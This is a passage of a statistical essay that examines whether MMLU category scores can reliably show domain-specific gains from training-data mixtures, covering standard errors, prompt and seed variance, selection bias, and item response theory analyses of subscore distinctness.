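|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned on the target | 24.2% | 30.4% | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| Learned on the proxy | 28.2% | 38.2% | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| Gain in points | 4.0 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Relative gain | 16.5% | 25.6% | 17.8% | 17.5% |

The researchers infer from the "relatively limited gains" in STEM that the method places less emphasis on features relevant to science and engineering, possibly because The Pile has little STEM text. The results hardly support this. STEM gained almost as much as the humanities and "other", and the researchers count the gain in "other" among the most notable, although its relative gain is only one percentage point larger than STEM's. STEM and "other" also started below 25%, so their relative gains are measured against scores no better than random guessing.

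A few subjects, including elementary mathematics and management, scored 0% in the version that learned on the target. A fault in the answer format or the scoring is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge, because a model that guesses evenly on 100 four-option questions has less than a one in a trillion chance of getting them all wrong. Ma and colleagues take the other version's higher scores in these subjects as a sign that it captured relationships between domains, but it may just have produced answers that the scoring program could read.

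The source weights are better evidence of what the method favours than the subject scores are, and the two don't always match. The weights of medical papers, legal text, mathematics problems and GitHub code fell during training. Yet the researchers name clinical knowledge, college medicine and jurisprudence among the subjects where their method does well, and its score on a programming test was more than twice the earlier method's. They attribute the programming result mainly to better overall training. If programming scores can improve while the weight of the main source of code falls, a weak STEM score is poor evidence that the method gave little weight to STEM text.

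The social sciences do stand out, with a gain of 7.8 points. But Ma and colleagues give no category scores for the rival methods, so the pattern may not be specific to theirs. The comparison with NVIDIA's 350-million-parameter models is instructive:

| | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CLIMB, a separate mixture tuned for each category | 28.7% | 29.6% | 39.4% |
| AC-ODM with a proxy, one model tuned for no category | 28.2% | 29.9% | 38.2% |

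The studies used different text, model sizes and prompts, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, the social sciences lead by 8 to 11 points in both studies, although only NVIDIA's researchers had tuned anything for that category. The lead probably comes largely from the questions, since GPT-3 and the Flan-T5 models also did best in the social sciences.

### What each use requires

A benchmark used as a search target has to rank data mixtures usefully, but it does not have to measure knowledge of a field. Small proxy models' scores must differ enough between mixtures to rank them, and the best mixture for a proxy must also be good for the larger target model. Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA have some evidence of this for general reasoning tests. When they replaced their 350-million-parameter proxies with 62-million-parameter ones, the 1-billion-parameter target model's average score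 fell only from 60.4% to 60.1%, still above the 57.9% from random sampling. Wettig and colleagues caution that their own mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not transfer across model sizes.

To measure progress with a category score, researchers have to change only the training data and keep the same questions, subject grouping, averaging method, amount of training and prompt. The prompt alone can matter as much as the data. Ma and colleagues' best model scored 30.0% on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt and 35.2% with five. That 5.2-point difference is larger than the social-science gain in NVIDIA's abstract.

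When researchers choose a data mixture for its effect on a category's score, that score becomes a weaker measure of progress in the domain. If developers tune a mixture on MMLU's social-science questions, they should also test it on social-science questions from another source, preferably in another format.

A broad category's score can also hide progress, because it can stay flat when one subject improves and another declines. Ma and colleagues saw a similar problem in training. When they merged The Pile's 22 sources into 11 groups and then into 5, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts held-out text, rose from 13.4 to 13.9 and then to 14.1. They explain that helpful and harmful effects can cancel out when related sources share a group.

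Showing that a model has gained expertise in a field requires the most evidence, because the category has to measure that field and the gain has to appear in real work. Researchers also have to score every data mixture on every category, as in the Weights & Biases filtering experiment.

A model can improve by five points and still be far from expert, so the level of a score matters as well as the gain. NVIDIA's best social-science model answered 41.79% of the questions correctly. If we assume, as a simplification, that it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 22% of the answers.

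## Checking that a category gain exceeds noise

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on NVIDIA's social-science mixture scored 41.79%. That was 5.10 points above random sampling (36.69%) and 1.13 points above the simpler search that kept the best of several random mixtures (40.66%). Diao and colleagues give no error bars for either comparison. Chance could have affected these results through the questions, how the evaluation program posed and graded them, the training run, or the choice of the winning mixture.

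### The sample of questions

A model that always gives its most likely answer gets the same score every time it takes the same test, so in a narrow sense the score has no error. Uncertainty comes in when the score stands for something wider. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. Another draw would have produced another score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between draws. For a model that answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, it is

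SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 41.79% on 3,077 social-science questions has a standard error of √(0.4179 × 0.5821 / 3,077) = 0.0089, or about 0.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 40% to 43.5%.

The standard error of the difference between two scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is larger than the error of either score and comes to about 1.3 points for two such models. The lead over random sampling is four times that, so chance variation in the questions is very unlikely to explain it. But the lead over the simpler search is less than one standard error, and its confidence interval runs from −1.3 to +3.6 points.

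At other model sizes, NVIDIA's three-round search led the simpler one by 1.40 points when the proxies and target both had 62 million parameters, and by 0.97 when both had 350 million. It trailed by 0.41 with 62-million-parameter proxies and a 350-million-parameter target. These mostly positive results hint at a small real advantage, but all the models answered the same test questions, so the same luck in the choice of questions affected every comparison.

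### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation above treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. Since they answered the same questions, a paired comparison is sharper. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better. The evidence comes from the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share d of the test, the standard error of the difference is approximately

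SE = √(d / n).

If the two models' correct answers were unrelated, the models would differ on about 48% of the questions, and this formula would give the same 1.3 points as before. Models that share a starting point and much of their training text should differ far less often. If they differ on 20% of the questions, the standard error falls to 0.8 points. NVIDIA's 1.13-point lead would then be 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The lead would be significant only if the models differed on no more than about 10% of the questions.

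To calculate d, a researcher needs both models' answers to every question, not just their overall scores. Miller recommends that developers who compare two models report the difference between their overall scores, the paired standard error of that difference and the correlation between the models' scores. For small models, a d of 20% may be too low. Under the know-or-guess simplification, if two models know the same 20% of the answers and guess the rest independently, one will be right and the other wrong on about 30% of the questions.

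Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct option can also reduce noise. Miller works through a true/false test on which these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance per question is 1/12 when the probability is the score, and 1/4 when the model's likelier answer is marked right or wrong. Scoring probabilities on this test therefore gives the same precision as marking answers right or wrong on three times as many questions. It also changes what the test measures, because a model that raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 20% scores higher but may still choose the wrong one.

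### Questions clustered by subject

These formulas assume that each question provides independent information. MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, breaks that assumption badly. A model that solves a problem in French will usually solve it in German too, so the 2,500 questions tell us less than their number suggests. Miller's correction is

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

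where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In tests of Anthropic's models, the correction raised the error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled the error.

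The natural way to group MMLU's questions is by subject. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models. They put the effective sample size "closer to 57 than to 14,042", because questions within a subject share their topic, source, authoring and format. Allowing for this grouping widened the standard errors by a median factor of 1.65 in their analysis of how question difficulty relates to features of the wording. That factor doesn't carry over directly to a comparison of two models, where what matters is how much the gain varies from subject to subject.

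The adjustment is needed only if the claim extends beyond the subjects tested. A claim about MMLU's social sciences covers just those 12 subjects. If the claim is about social science in general, the 12 subjects are a sample, and a test that included anthropology might have shown a different gain. The two psychology subjects are so large that the 12 subjects count as only about 8.5 equal ones. If the true gain varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 3 points, the choice of subjects therefore adds a standard error of 3/√8.5, or about 1 point. Combined with the paired error of 0.8 points, this gives a total standard error of about 1.3 points. A gain of 5 points would still be statistically significant by a wide margin, but a gain of 1.5 points would not be significant.

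### Prompt and scoring set-up

Adding questions does not reduce errors caused by how a program presents and marks the questions. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang tested 25 models with simple, nearly identical prompts and compared the results with the developers' published scores. Claude 2.1 scored 5.0 points lower than its developer had reported, and Gemma 7B scored 1.8 points higher. Google had reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using a special method that included step-by-step reasoning, but the figure was 83.7% with the usual five worked examples. Some differences have mundane causes, such as Claude 3 replying in full sentences until the researchers told it to answer with a single letter.

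Prompts affect some models' scores much more than others', so their effects don't cancel out when models are compared. In *DAWN-ICL* (2024), a study of prompting methods, worked examples raised one model's high school biology score from 71.0% to 73.6% and another's from 54.2% to 65.5%. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 16.8 points to 8.1.

A change in evaluation set-up can even look like a domain-specific gain. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep reasoning when told not to, and reports scores for the small model Qwen3-4B under several set-ups. Between two of them, its score fell from 72.6% to 59.3% in anatomy and rose from 64% to 78% in college mathematics. A reader who saw the two sets of scores in separate papers might conclude that new training data had improved mathematics at the expense of medicine.

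Rankings are also noisy. Paquin and Jain found seven pairs of duplicate checkpoints (saved copies of a model) whose overall accuracy agreed to within 0.1%. Half of these pairs were still three or more places apart in the STEM ranking, and one pair was 23 places apart. They treat shifts of fewer than about ten places as noise.

Besides using the same prompt for both models, developers should therefore repeat the comparison with a few other reasonable prompts. If the gain appears with only one prompt, it may be due more to that prompt than to improvement in the domain.

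### Training seed

A training program uses random numbers to shuffle the text and, when training starts from scratch, to set the model's first parameters. A number called the seed determines the random sequence. Developers who train twice on the same mixture with different seeds will get slightly different models with different scores. This variation is another source of error when developers judge a mixture's general effect from a single run.

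Let τ be the typical shift in a category's score when developers retrain with a new seed. If they train R models on each of two mixtures, the standard error of the difference becomes roughly

SE = √(d/n + 2τ²/R).

With d = 0.2, 3,077 questions and a τ of 1 point, the error is 1.6 points for one run per mixture and 1.0 for five. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. These values of τ are illustrative, so developers have to measure it for their own models and benchmark by training the matched control several times. This is practical with proxies, since training five of NVIDIA's would take less than 4% of the GPU time of one run of the larger target.

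NVIDIA's paper contains an indirect hint about the size of this variation. Diao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with seven settings for the number of clusters and concluded that the method was not particularly sensitive to them, but scores on ARC-Challenge, one of the reasoning tests, ranged from 39.9% to 41.3%. That 1.4-point spread reflects both the settings and luck, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. But it is larger than the 1.13 points by which the social-science mixture beat the simpler search.

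### Choosing the best of many mixtures

NVIDIA's search scored 112 proxies on validation questions. If the validation set has about 335 social-science questions, an accuracy near 41% has a standard error of √(0.41 × 0.59 / 335), or 2.7 points. If all 112 mixtures were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would still, by luck, be on average about 2.5 standard errors, or nearly 7 points, above its true value. A developer who reported the winner's validation score would therefore report a large gain even though no mixture was better than the others.

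In practice the effect is smaller, because the proxies all answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every proxy's score, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Only the part of the error that differs between proxies does. If any two of them differ on 20% of the questions, this part is √(0.2 / (2 × 335)), or 1.7 points, and the winner's average excess falls to about 4.4 points.

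Real differences between mixtures reduce the excess further, since a mixture that is truly better can score highest with less help from noise. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the excess would be about 2.9 points. NVIDIA's predictor should also reduce the excess, because it does not simply pick the highest result.

A fresh test set, such as the one behind NVIDIA's published figures, removes the bias. The winner may have ranked first because a few validation questions happened to suit it, but that advantage does not carry over to new questions, so its expected score on them is its true score. Training a new model on the winning mixture likewise removes any advantage the winning proxy gained by chance in training.

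This protection disappears if developers also use the test set to choose, for example by scoring ten finished models and reporting the best. Choosing which category to headline is also a form of selection. Suppose there are four categories with no true gain in any of them, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best category would still show a gain of 0.8 points on average.

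### How many questions a gain requires

Developers can work out before an experiment whether a test is large enough. For two models that answer the same questions, each marked right or wrong, Miller's sample-size formula becomes approximately

n = 7.84 d / δ²,

where δ is the true gain, written as a proportion. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is real. With d = 0.2, a 5-point gain needs about 630 questions. A 1.5-point gain needs about 7,000, more than any MMLU category has.

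Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and so advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that the scores are probabilities with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. It also uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences, which should be 1/12, and correcting this lowers the answer to about 730. When answers are marked right or wrong and d = 0.2, detecting the same difference takes about 1,740 questions, so 1,000 is too few for many comparisons of data mixtures.

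Turned round, the formula gives the smallest true gain that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

| Set of questions | Number | Smallest gain if models differ on 10% | Smallest gain if models differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Humanities | 4,705 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Social sciences | 3,077 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
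| Econometrics | 114 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Smallest subjects | 100 | 8.9 | 12.5 |

These figures allow only for the sample of questions, so variation from seeds and prompts would make them larger.

A 100-question subject can reveal a large change, such as a rise from 40% to 55%, but usually not an ordinary gain. With d = 0.2, a true gain of 5 points would show up only about one time in five. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that the training data had no effect. Pooling information across related subjects can recover some of the lost precision.

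### Subject scores before and after training on laboratory protocols

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, built Thoth, a pair of models that write instructions for biology experiments. They started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and first trained them further on a large collection of laboratory protocols. To check whether this had damaged the models' general knowledge, they scored all 57 MMLU subjects before and after. These are some of the changes, in percentage points:

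| Subject | Questions | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 100 | +1.0 | +13.0 |
| Jurisprudence | 108 | +4.6 | −7.4 |
| High school geography | 198 | +5.1 | −2.0 |
| Electrical engineering | 145 | −3.4 | +3.4 |
| High school biology | 310 | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| College biology | 144 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Average of all 57 subjects | | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the protocols preserved general capability and improved performance in certain disciplines. The averages support the first conclusion. Their standard errors, estimated from the spread of score changes across subjects, are about 0.3 and 0.4 points, so a general loss of more than a point is unlikely.

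The evidence for improvements in particular disciplines is much weaker. If the protocols had taught the models something about certain subjects, the same subjects should tend to improve in both models. Across the 57 subjects, however, the two models' changes have a correlation of about −0.17, close to what unrelated numbers would give. Chance alone would produce subject-level changes as large as those observed if about 8% of the smaller model's answers and 15% of the larger model's differed after training. The seemingly large changes for jurisprudence in the table amount to five more correct answers in one model and eight fewer in the other.

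The 13-point rise in global facts is harder to dismiss as noise. It is about three standard errors if the larger model's answers changed between right and wrong on a fifth of the questions. That would be strong evidence if the subject had been picked in advance, but among 57 subjects of this size, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one would move that far by luck. The starting score is also suspicious, because before the new training the larger model scored 44% in global facts, below the smaller model's 51%.

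High school mathematics has a similar but stranger gap. The original 8B model scored 67.4%, while the original 4B model scored 95.2%. A 28-point difference on 270 questions is too large to be chance. The scoring program may have failed to read many of the larger model's answers.

Training on laboratory protocols would be most likely to improve scores in biology. Both models scored higher on high school biology and slightly lower on college biology. Across the two subjects, the larger model answered 11 more of the 454 questions correctly, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. That is about 1.6 standard errors if its answers changed between right and wrong on a tenth of the questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this large, Sun and colleagues would have needed about 1,300 biology questions, nearly three times as many as MMLU has.

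## Whether category scores separate different abilities

A gain in a category score that exceeds noise may still reflect general improvement. If models rank in much the same order across categories, a rise in one category's score is weak evidence of progress in that field in particular. Researchers have examined whether the categories measure different abilities by comparing how large numbers of models answer the same questions.

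### One ability or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence underlies people's results on very different mental tests. Later psychologists, including Louis Thurstone in the 1930s, argued for several separable abilities. Researchers now debate the same question about language models. If a general factor dominates MMLU, its four category scores largely measure the same thing.

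Most of the studies use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when aᵢ is 1 and 88% when aᵢ is 2. Strong and weak models do equally well on a question with zero discrimination, so it provides no information about ability. The formula fits MMLU imperfectly because a weak model's predicted chance can fall toward zero, while guessing among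 four options gives a 25% chance.

Researchers who estimate a single θ for each model assume that one ability underlies all its scores. They can instead estimate two θs per model, such as one for STEM and one for everything else, along with the latent correlation, which is the correlation between the two abilities after removing measurement error. A simpler method divides the raw correlation between two scores by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores' reliabilities. Reliability is the share of score variation that reflects real differences between test-takers. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80, the latent correlation is 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89.

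### Fifty-six subjects and one main direction

Xie and colleagues used a public leaderboard's archive to analyse the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. The correlations between the models' accuracy in each pair of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. Measurement error lowers these correlations, especially because half the subjects have 173 questions or fewer, so the typical correlation would probably be higher without it.

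They then estimated a general ability for each model and compared the ranking it gives with the ranking in each subject. These are some of the results:

| Subject | Category | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | social sciences | 1.000 |
| High school macroeconomics | social sciences | 0.999 |
| College biology | STEM | 0.997 |
| Professional law | humanities | 0.993 |
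| Econometrics | social sciences | 0.968 |
| Formal logic | humanities | 0.961 |
| High school physics | STEM | 0.906 |
| Moral scenarios | humanities | 0.901 |
| High school mathematics | STEM | 0.886 |
| Global facts | other | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | STEM | 0.442 |

The perfect and near-perfect figures need some caution because the scoring method is designed to pull each subject's estimate towards the general one. Noise may explain part of the low figures for college mathematics and global facts, since each has only 100 questions and weak models mostly guess at hard mathematics.

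All 12 social-science subjects have rank correlations of at least 0.968 with general ability, while those for STEM subjects range from 0.442 to 0.997. Of the ten subjects that depart furthest from general ability on Xie and colleagues' main measure, eight are STEM subjects that rely on mathematics, physics or computing, and the other two are formal logic and econometrics. The main division is therefore between quantitative subjects and the rest, and it splits the STEM category, since biology groups with psychology and law.

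In the running example of a social-science mixture, a gain in MMLU's social sciences score would be especially hard to tell apart from general improvement, because that category looks like one of the purest measures of general ability in the benchmark. A developer who adds mathematics text has a better chance of seeing a distinct effect, but would see it more clearly in the mathematics subjects than in the STEM total. Xie and colleagues conclude that one general ability may not be enough to explain the scores, particularly in the quantitative subjects.

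They also estimated zero discrimination for 2,589 questions, nearly a fifth of the total. Models answered only 17.1% of these correctly on average, which is worse than guessing, and the models that did better on them tended to have slightly lower general ability. These questions were especially common in virology, college chemistry and professional law, where the expert review by Gema and colleagues found many faults. Wrong answer keys would produce this result, but so would wrong options that capable models tend to choose.

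### Two abilities that are almost the same

Paquin and Jain tested MMLU's own grouping more directly. They fitted two IRT models to the answers of their 1,000 language models. The first used a single ability for each language model, while the second used separate STEM and non-STEM abilities, with each question depending only on the ability MMLU's designers assigned it to.

The latent correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability was 0.965. As a check without IRT, Paquin and Jain correlated scores on equally long sets of STEM and non-STEM questions, corrected for reliability, and got 0.977. The correlation stayed below 1 in all 200 random splits, so the two abilities are distinct, but only slightly.

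They also hid 5% of the answers while fitting, then checked how well each version predicted them. The version with two abilities did better by 243.6 units of log-likelihood, about eight standard errors. This is very strong evidence of a difference, but the difference is small. Across the 703,696 hidden answers, the second ability multiplies the probability given to the actual answer by about 1.0003 on average.

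For most models, measuring STEM and non-STEM ability separately adds little. Paquin and Jain put both abilities on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between them was less than 0.25 for 83.5% of the models. A few models had much larger gaps. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had a STEM ability 0.88 higher than its non-STEM ability, more than four times the standard deviation of the gaps. Paquin and Jain describe such models as tuned for reasoning, but Xie and colleagues list Qwen2-72B as a pretrained model. If that label is right, the STEM lead probably arose during pretraining, which would be a rare hint that the choice of pretraining text can separate the two abilities.

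Small differences in ability can still change which models someone chooses. The 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores include 11 (22%) that are not among the 50 best in STEM. Paquin and Jain checked how much of this comes from STEM being a smaller set of questions. Random sets of the same number of questions changed 14.4% of the choices, and random groups of 19 whole subjects changed 22.4%. By this measure, STEM differs from the whole test no more than a random group of subjects does. They therefore treat the 22% as a practical drawback of relying on the overall score, not as independent proof of separate abilities.

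Their broader conclusion, that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts and not reasoning, has weaker support. It relies on nine measures of each question's wording, such as the length of its chains of reasoning and the share of words that name particular people or places. Together they explain about 7% of the variation in difficulty within STEM and less than 4% outside it. After the strictest statistical corrections, only the share of names affected difficulty in clearly different ways in the two groups. Names tended to make STEM questions harder but had no such effect elsewhere. Some STEM questions may therefore be hard for reasons that don't apply to other subjects, even though the same models tend to do well on both.

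### Eight domains in Humanity's Last Exam

A harder test might separate abilities that MMLU does not. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) looks for separate abilities behind the eight subject domains of Humanity's Last Exam. It uses the multiple-choice questions without images, which make up about a fifth of the exam. The analysis includes 29 models and 428 questions, after excluding questions that no model answered correctly and models with many missing answers.

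If the domains reflect different abilities, models' results on two chemistry questions should be more strongly correlated than their results on a chemistry question and a history question. The domain labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. Because labels will explain a little variation by chance, Sharma and colleagues simulated exams in which a single ability determined every answer. The labels explained 3.1% on average in those simulations, and the real figure would have needed to exceed 4.2% to count as evidence of separate abilities.

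Two other measures gave the same result. After allowing for general ability, answers to questions from the same domain were hardly more alike than answers to questions from different domains. Models' abilities in the four largest domains correlated with their overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. With so few models, a single ability can produce correlations this low. In the simulations of a single ability, the lowest correlation averaged 0.82.

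The fourth measure gave a different result from the first three. Sharma and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy in each domain and correlated the rankings for every pair of domains. The median correlation was 0.43, whereas a single ability would have produced about 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the single-ability simulations gave a median as low as 0.43.

They also simulated exams with two or three separate abilities, to see how often each measure would notice them:

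| True correlation between abilities | Domain labels | Similarity of answers within domains | Domain ability against overall ability | Rankings across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 26–37% | 9–12% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 55–72% | 17–21% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72–87% | 37–57% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84–97% | 74–85% | 80–97% |

The study's most sensitive measure would usually have detected separate abilities if they correlated at 0.8 or less, and it detected none. If they correlated at 0.9, it would have missed them about two times in three. With 29 models, the study could not reliably have detected a separation as slight as the one in MMLU, so its mostly negative results don't contradict Paquin and Jain.

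The odd result for rankings is harder to explain. Abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6 would produce a similar result, but the other measures should then have detected them easily. Models may have individual strengths that cut across the eight labels, which the simulations did not include. Or the simulations may have spread the models out too evenly. Most of the 29 models had similar abilities, with a few far above or below, and models with similar abilities swap ranks easily. Either way, the exam's domain scores are a poor basis for saying that one model is better at chemistry and another at biology.

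### When a separate score is worth reporting

Testing organisations face this problem whenever they report a subscore, a score on one part of a test, beside the total. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* requires testers who report more than one score to show that the scores are distinct. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding when a subscore is worth reporting. Testers now compare how well the observed subscore and the observed total estimate a person's true subscore, the one that a perfectly reliable test would give. If the total is the better estimate, the subscore adds nothing and may mislead.

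Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, illustrate the rule with a test for future primary school teachers that has 30 questions in each of four subjects. An invented candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but close to the average overall. Her mathematics subscore alone puts her true score at 13.1, while her total puts it at 18.3. To choose between such estimates, they compare how much of the variation in true subscores each one captures:

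| Subject | Captured by the subscore | Captured by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The first column gives each subscore's reliability. Only the mathematics subscore passes. In science, the total score is a better indicator of a candidate's ability than the score on the 30 science questions.

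Subscores often fail the rule. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied it to a range of operational tests and ran simulations to see what makes subscores useful. According to Sinharay and colleagues, 16 of the 25 tests surveyed had no subscore that added value, although several of them reported subscores. The simulations suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs about 20 questions or more and a latent correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

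MMLU's STEM score has 3,153 questions and a latent correlation of 0.965 with the rest of the test, so it clears the first threshold easily and misses the second. That second threshold comes from short tests, however, and greater reliability can make up for a high correlation. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a way to weigh the two:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × (reliability of the subscore) − 0.67 × (latent correlation with the rest of the test).

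A subscore adds information beyond the total if the value is above 1. The value for the STEM score is 1.01 with a reliability of 0.995, but 0.96 with a reliability of 0.90. The equation is an approximation fitted to simulated human tests, but applying the rule directly gives the same two results, assuming STEM and non-STEM accuracy vary equally between models. A STEM score can therefore be worth reporting alongside the MMLU total, but only if it is extremely reliable. For closer cases, *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether the added value is statistically significant.

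Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. At an accuracy near 45%, a STEM score based on 3,153 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, as might happen on a public leaderboard, that error accounts for 0.5% of the variance, and the reliability is 0.995. If the standard deviation is 2.8 points, the same error accounts for 10% of the variance, and the reliability drops to 0.90. Proxy models of one size, trained on different data mixtures, will often have scores this close together, so the STEM score may be less informative in a mixing study than on a leaderboard.

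### Subtracting one category from another

A claim that a model is especially good at STEM depends on the gap between two scores. Subtraction removes what the scores have in common, which for STEM and non-STEM is nearly everything, but keeps the errors of both. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on cognitive tests, describes this as the main reason why differences between highly correlated scores are less reliable than the scores themselves. If the two scores vary equally, the reliability of their difference is

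r_D = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities and c is the raw correlation between the scores. This is the formula given in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*.

Take the latent correlation of 0.965 and suppose that both scores have a reliability of 0.995. Measurement error lowers the raw correlation slightly, to 0.965 × 0.995 = 0.960. The formula then gives

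r_D = (1.990 − 1.920) / (2 − 1.920) ≈ 0.87.

With reliabilities of 0.90, the raw correlation is 0.8685 and

r_D = (1.800 − 1.737) / (2 − 1.737) ≈ 0.24.

A fairly small loss of reliability in the two scores thus removes most of the information in the gap between them. At 0.87, a ranking of models by their STEM advantage is mostly real. At 0.24, three-quarters of the variation in that advantage is error. The table extends the calculation to other values:

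| Latent correlation | Each score's reliability 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 0.965 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.977 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Sinharay and colleagues split the mathematics and science questions of the teachers' test into three short forms of similar difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 373 candidates scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, so they seemed stronger in science. On each of the other two forms, only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics.

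An unreliable gap is also of little use for prediction. Haberman (2008), in *Subscores and Validity*, proves a limit on how much a subscore can add to the total score when predicting an outside result, such as job performance. The share of variation explained can rise by no more than the reliability of the part of the subscore that the total does not predict. If that part is mostly noise, adding a STEM score to the MMLU total will hardly improve predictions of performance on engineering work.

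These coefficients describe how well a test distinguishes individual models, not whether a data mixture has an effect on average. Suppose that new text raises the social-science scores of ten models by 5 points each and their STEM scores by 1 point each. Every model gains 4 points more in social science than in STEM. Because this true difference doesn't vary between models, its reliability is zero, even though the effect is real. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on psychophysiological measures, makes the same point about change that is equal for everyone. Low reliability therefore undermines a claim to have found the most STEM-specialised of 112 proxies, but an average difference between a mixture and its matched control should be judged by its standard error.

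The figure of 0.24 also combines a reliability typical of similar models with a latent correlation taken from very different ones. The latent correlation might be lower among models of the same size. If it were 0.80, the reliability of the gap would be 0.64.

### Correlation across models and the effect of data

If a school gave a vocabulary test and a running test to children aged 5 to 15, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. This correlation would not show that learning new words makes a child run faster. Among ten-year-olds, the two scores might be almost unrelated.

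Model size may have the same effect as age. The models in Xie and colleagues' sample range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and those in Paquin and Jain's from 3.2 million to over 180 billion. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Suppose that STEM and non-STEM ability are each the sum of a shared part that depends on size and a separate part that depends on training text, and that the two text parts are unrelated. If size accounts for 96.5% of the variation in each ability, the latent correlation between them will be 0.965, even though training text affects them separately.

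Under these assumptions, domain-specific gains of a realistic size are still possible. If the abilities have a standard deviation of 12.5 points across models, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. In the AC-ODM study by Ma and colleagues, the social sciences gained about 3.5 points more than the average of the other categories. An effect that developers would want to report can therefore have little influence on a correlation across a leaderboard.

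Kearns provides the most direct evidence that model size can be mistaken for ability. Kearns applied a standard analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared between tasks. The analysis did not use the models' sizes, yet size explained 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that such a general factor is best explained as a stand-in for scale.

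Some of Kearns's other results weaken that conclusion. In the preferred version of the analysis, which includes size, the general factor splits into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But that version also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve without size, the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore seems to come from the curve rather than from including size.

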